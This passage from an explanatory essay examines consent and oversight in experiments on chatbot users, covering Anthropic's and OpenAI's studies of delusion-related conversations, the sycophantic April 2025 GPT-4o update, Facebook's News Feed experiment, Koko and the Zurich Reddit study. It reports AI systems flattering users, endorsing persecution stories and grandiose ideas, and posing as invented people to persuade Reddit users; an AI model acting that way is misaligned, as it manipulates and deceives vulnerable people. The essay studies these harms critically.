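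Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also studies conversations, using software that summarises and groups them so that its staff see patterns rather than individual users. In 2025 it estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were about emotional support, advice or companionship. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, is more relevant to delusions. It searched 1.5 million conversations for cases in which Claude might distort a user's view of reality, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and included Claude endorsing users' stories of persecution and their grand ideas about themselves. Users rated such conversations higher than others. The rate of severe cases isn't comparable with OpenAI's figure, because Anthropic counted conversations by what the chatbot did and OpenAI counted people by what they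 seemed to be suffering from.

Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* recounts a warning from Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Raicu points out that OpenAI presented its estimate under a headline claim that it had cut bad responses by 65% to 80%. Selective publication doesn't make the published numbers wrong, but it means that silence since October 2025 is not evidence that the problem has shrunk.

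### The trial by OpenAI and MIT

The two groups also ran a randomised trial, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. They recruited participants through CloudResearch, a website for paid volunteers, and paid them $100 for completing the study. Participants gave informed consent, and WCG, a commercial ethics board, approved the trial. Each person got a special ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

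Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. They had an average age of 40, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign how much people used it, so lonely people may have used it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

The trial provides almost no evidence about psychosis or mania. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, socializing, dependence and problematic use. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, far less than the hours of use that people in published cases describe. If OpenAI's estimate applied to this sample, the expected number of the 981 participants showing signs of an emergency in a given week would be less than one. Anyone who became ill would probably have been among the 1,558 people who didn't finish.

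The researchers suggested that ChatGPT should prompt people in very long sessions to take a break. According to employees quoted in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a longer version of the Times investigation, some at OpenAI thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The idea was dropped and revived only months later, after reports of severe harm. Before a trial, an outside board can ask a company who will act on a bad result, but it can't make the company act on one.

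### An update tested on users

Phang and colleagues wrote that users should be told about any experiment relating to their emotional well-being and should opt in to it. Within weeks, OpenAI was testing a more sycophantic chatbot on people who had not opted in.

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users one version of a product and others another, then compares what they do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company runs such tests on a small number of users before a release and looks at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the version of GPT-4o tested in April 2025 and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers thought it felt wrong. OpenAI released it to everyone on April 25, and it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged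 impulsive acts. Three days later the company began replacing it with a March version, which Sam Altman, its chief executive, had also called too sycophantic.

Morrin and colleagues found that most of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm placed it between April and September 2025. They note the April update and the memory across chats that was introduced that month, but also that more people were using chatbots by then. Their data can't separate these explanations.

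OpenAI's data might show whether a more agreeable chatbot increases signs of psychosis or mania. The company randomly assigned users to an ordinary or a more agreeable version of ChatGPT, a comparison that outside researchers lack, and later built a system to detect such signs. It could run that system on conversations from the old test. If 0.07% of users showed signs with the ordinary version, about 34,000 users on each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and the analysis would expose nobody to anything new. The result would need careful interpretation, because a more agreeable chatbot might draw out strange ideas without making anyone ill, but it would be better evidence than any collection of case reports.

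OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases, treat a model's behavioural problems as reasons to block its launch, and in some cases add a test phase for volunteers. Using volunteers would solve the consent problem for that phase, but people who sign up to try new chatbots are unlikely to resemble those who become delusional.

### Facebook's News Feed

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in *Proceedings of the National Academy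 of Sciences* in June 2014.

Nobody had asked the users for consent to the experiment. The authors argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they signed up, but Kashmir Hill, then at Forbes, reported that Facebook added the word "research" to the policy four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that he was not engaged in research on people because he had seen only the results, so its ethics board did not review the study. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern, noting that its own policy was to follow the Common Rule but that Facebook had been under no obligation to do so when it collected the data. Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused, and Facebook set up internal guidelines and a review panel for sensitive research.

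The small average effect that defenders of the experiment cite, at most 0.02 standard deviations, could hide a few people who were badly affected, as averages can in the sycophancy experiments on the general public. The average would also be 0.02 if one person in 50 had shifted by a whole standard deviation and nobody else had changed. The researchers had no psychiatric histories to check and no plan for finding users who got worse. During the week of the experiment, a paranoid user's suspicion that somebody was controlling what he saw would have been correct.

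### Koko's machine-written sympathy

Koko is a non-profit service on which people in distress exchange supportive messages with volunteers. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3, an AI model from OpenAI, to provide support to about 4,000 people. Volunteers could have the model draft a reply, then edit it or send it unchanged. Recipients rated these messages higher than those written by people alone, and response times halved. Morris wrote that Koko had dropped the feature because the sympathy felt empty once people learned that a machine had helped.

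Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in crisis. Morris replied that users had known about the feature while it was running, and that the work would have been exempt from consent requirements. Koko had not submitted the work to an ethics board, and had no duty to, because it was a private organization without federal funding for the work. The dispute over what users knew is a reason for review, because a board would have had the exact wording of the notice on file.

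Koko's users were by definition in distress, so the experiment reached people at risk by design. Faster replies are good for most of them, but a person becoming manic could have received warm answers within a minute all night, when a human volunteer might have gone to bed. A paranoid person who learned that software had helped write a kind stranger's messages might have taken this as proof that the other strangers were partly software too. Koko could have reduced both risks by disclosing the AI's role in the first line of each message and limiting the feature to daytime.

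Mills Rodrigo reports that Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee have since banned AI systems designed for mental health treatment, though the bans don't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT. They may not cover a volunteer who sends an AI-drafted message, either.

### AI accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second AI model first guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. Its instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. In a draft paper,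 the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones.

A university ethics commission that reviewed the plan called it exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, as Swiss law requires a binding review only for health research. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the commission again. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after finishing it, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. Reddit's chief lawyer threatened legal action, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team agreed not to publish. The commission said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities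 in advance.

The university initially called the risk of trauma minimal, but it was not minimal for a paranoid reader. Someone who believed that strangers online were impostors who had studied his past would have been right, and the moderators' announcement, though honesty required it, would have confirmed his belief. A manic person who posted a grand theory in the middle of the night might have ended up arguing with an untiring machine that had an invented life story. The researchers reviewed the text of each comment before posting it, but the danger came from who might read it.

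### The case for testing without asking

Companies compare versions of their products constantly, and most comparisons are harmless. If they needed signed consent for every change of wording, they would probably make the changes without testing them, and users would be no safer. Releasing one version to everybody is also an experiment, but without a comparison group. On this view, outrage at A/B tests penalises companies for measuring the effects of their changes. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019, across 16 studies with 5,873 people, that many respondents objected to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they did not object to imposing either one on everyone.

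The argument is sound, but it assumes that the company measures what matters. In April 2025 OpenAI measured whether people liked the new version and came back to it. Someone developing a delusion may like the chatbot and come back every night, so the test counted one of the warning signs as success. The incentive to increase use persists. According to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5%.

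There is a stronger case for monitoring for danger without individual consent. When the sycophantic updates came out, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not psychological distress, and the company didn't see how widespread the disturbing conversations were. If it had monitored only people who agreed, it would have missed many of the most suspicious users. But somebody has to read what the software flags, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up. Companies should say plainly that staff may read conversations. Some users will find that frightening, but they would have more reason for fear if they later learned that the company had hidden it.

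Before a test begins, a company can't ask people at risk for consent because it doesn't know who they are, and finding out means reading their messages. Once it is monitoring messages anyway, it can remove any account that shows signs of psychosis or mania from all experiments and switch it to the most cautious version of the chatbot available. It can also let every user opt out of experiments. Few people would do so, but someone recovering from an episode, or a relative helping them, might.

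A test's purpose alone is a poor guide to whether it needs consent. Companies should ask people to opt in, and seek review from an outside board, whenever they intend to change users' mood, attachment or beliefs, a principle Phang and colleagues accepted. But nobody at OpenAI intended the April update to have those effects. Companies running ordinary tests of a chatbot's personality should therefore also count signs of delusion, mania and suicidal thinking separately for each version, and stop the release if the counts reach a set threshold.

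### Outside checks

The table shows what each proposed remedy could have done about the April 2025 update if it had been in place.

| Remedy | What it could have done | Why it might have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary ethics board | Asked how the A/B test would detect harm | OpenAI could have treated the test as product work and never submitted it |
| Journal and conference rules | Nothing | OpenAI released a product, not a paper |
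| Sharing harm reports | Shown outsiders the strange emails that users sent in March | The company would decide which messages counted as harm |
| State reporting laws | Little, since the reports concern suicide | A user can be delusional without mentioning suicide |
| EU data access | Let researchers compare conversations before and after | Applications take months, so the findings would have come afterwards |

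A voluntary review board works when a company wants it to, as in the trial with MIT, but it is weak because the company chooses which studies to submit and pays the fee. An advisory council is even weaker unless it can stop a launch. A company could make voluntary review more credible by publishing a list of the kinds of tests it will always submit, so that outsiders could notice when it didn't submit one.

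Journals and conferences can refuse papers on studies that had no ethics review, and many already ask authors whether there was one. The Facebook case shows that a company can get around this by collecting the data first and bringing in academic authors later. A stricter rule would cover how the data were collected, no matter who collected them. But it might also lead companies to publish less, and a journal's refusal is a mild penalty for a company that can keep its findings to itself.

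Moore and colleagues want chatbot companies to share anonymised reports, including borderline cases, much as drug companies must report serious side effects to regulators. This is probably the most useful remedy for rare harms, because one company sees more cases in a week than researchers have collected in total. The reports would need a common definition, which OpenAI and Anthropic lack, as their incompatible figures show. Identifying details would need the same care as those in donated logs.

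California has the most developed state law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026. From July 2027, it requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and how they respond to suicidal thoughts. New York's law has no such requirement, and the laws that Washington and Oregon passed this year focus on telling users that they are talking to a machine and on protecting minors, according to Mills Rodrigo. California could extend its reports to signs of psychosis and mania without building a new system. Counts alone would be hard to interpret, though, because a company that looks harder for cases will find more and appear more dangerous.

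The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by letting researchers vetted by a national regulator demand data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study risks that include serious harm to mental well-being. The procedure opened in October 2025. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Only services that the European Commission has formally designated must comply, and lawmakers had social networks, online shops and search engines in mind. OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, but designating that feature might not give researchers access to private conversations about other things.

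Legal access also raises the consent problem again, because a university researcher who obtained a million private conversations by law would hold the words of people who never heard of the study. It is better for researchers to write the analysis, run it on the company's computers under supervision and take away only totals. They could then check a figure such as the 0.07% without reading more than a small sample of the conversations.

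### Company money

Until such access exists, many outside researchers will depend on companies for money, models or data. Besides the support for the Stanford work, Hamilton Morrin and Thomas Pollak of the King's College London team declare mental health research funding from OpenAI. Morrin and colleagues say this funding was unrelated to their study of the 185 reports and that OpenAI had no role in the study. Four of the MIT trial's eleven authors worked for OpenAI.

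The Stanford and King's papers are both critical of ChatGPT, so the funding evidently didn't prevent unfavourable findings. Evidence from medicine is still a reason for caution. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored drug and device studies were about 27% more likely to report favourable results than other studies, and the usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsors can influence results without altering the data, through the choice of question and comparison. In this field, a company might readily fund research on how chatbots should respond to delusional users but be less interested in whether its latest update made some users delusional.

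Refusing company money would leave the work to the few teams with public grants and to the companies themselves. Ethics boards can instead read the funding agreement. They should check that the researchers may publish without the company's approval, that the company can't see identifiable data or withdraw access to its models because of the findings, and that the team has registered its main questions before it starts. If the company supplies the data, the board should also ask what data it withheld. Companies could remove much of the problem by paying into a common fund that an independent body distributes, so that researchers whose findings embarrass a company don't have to ask that company for their next grant.
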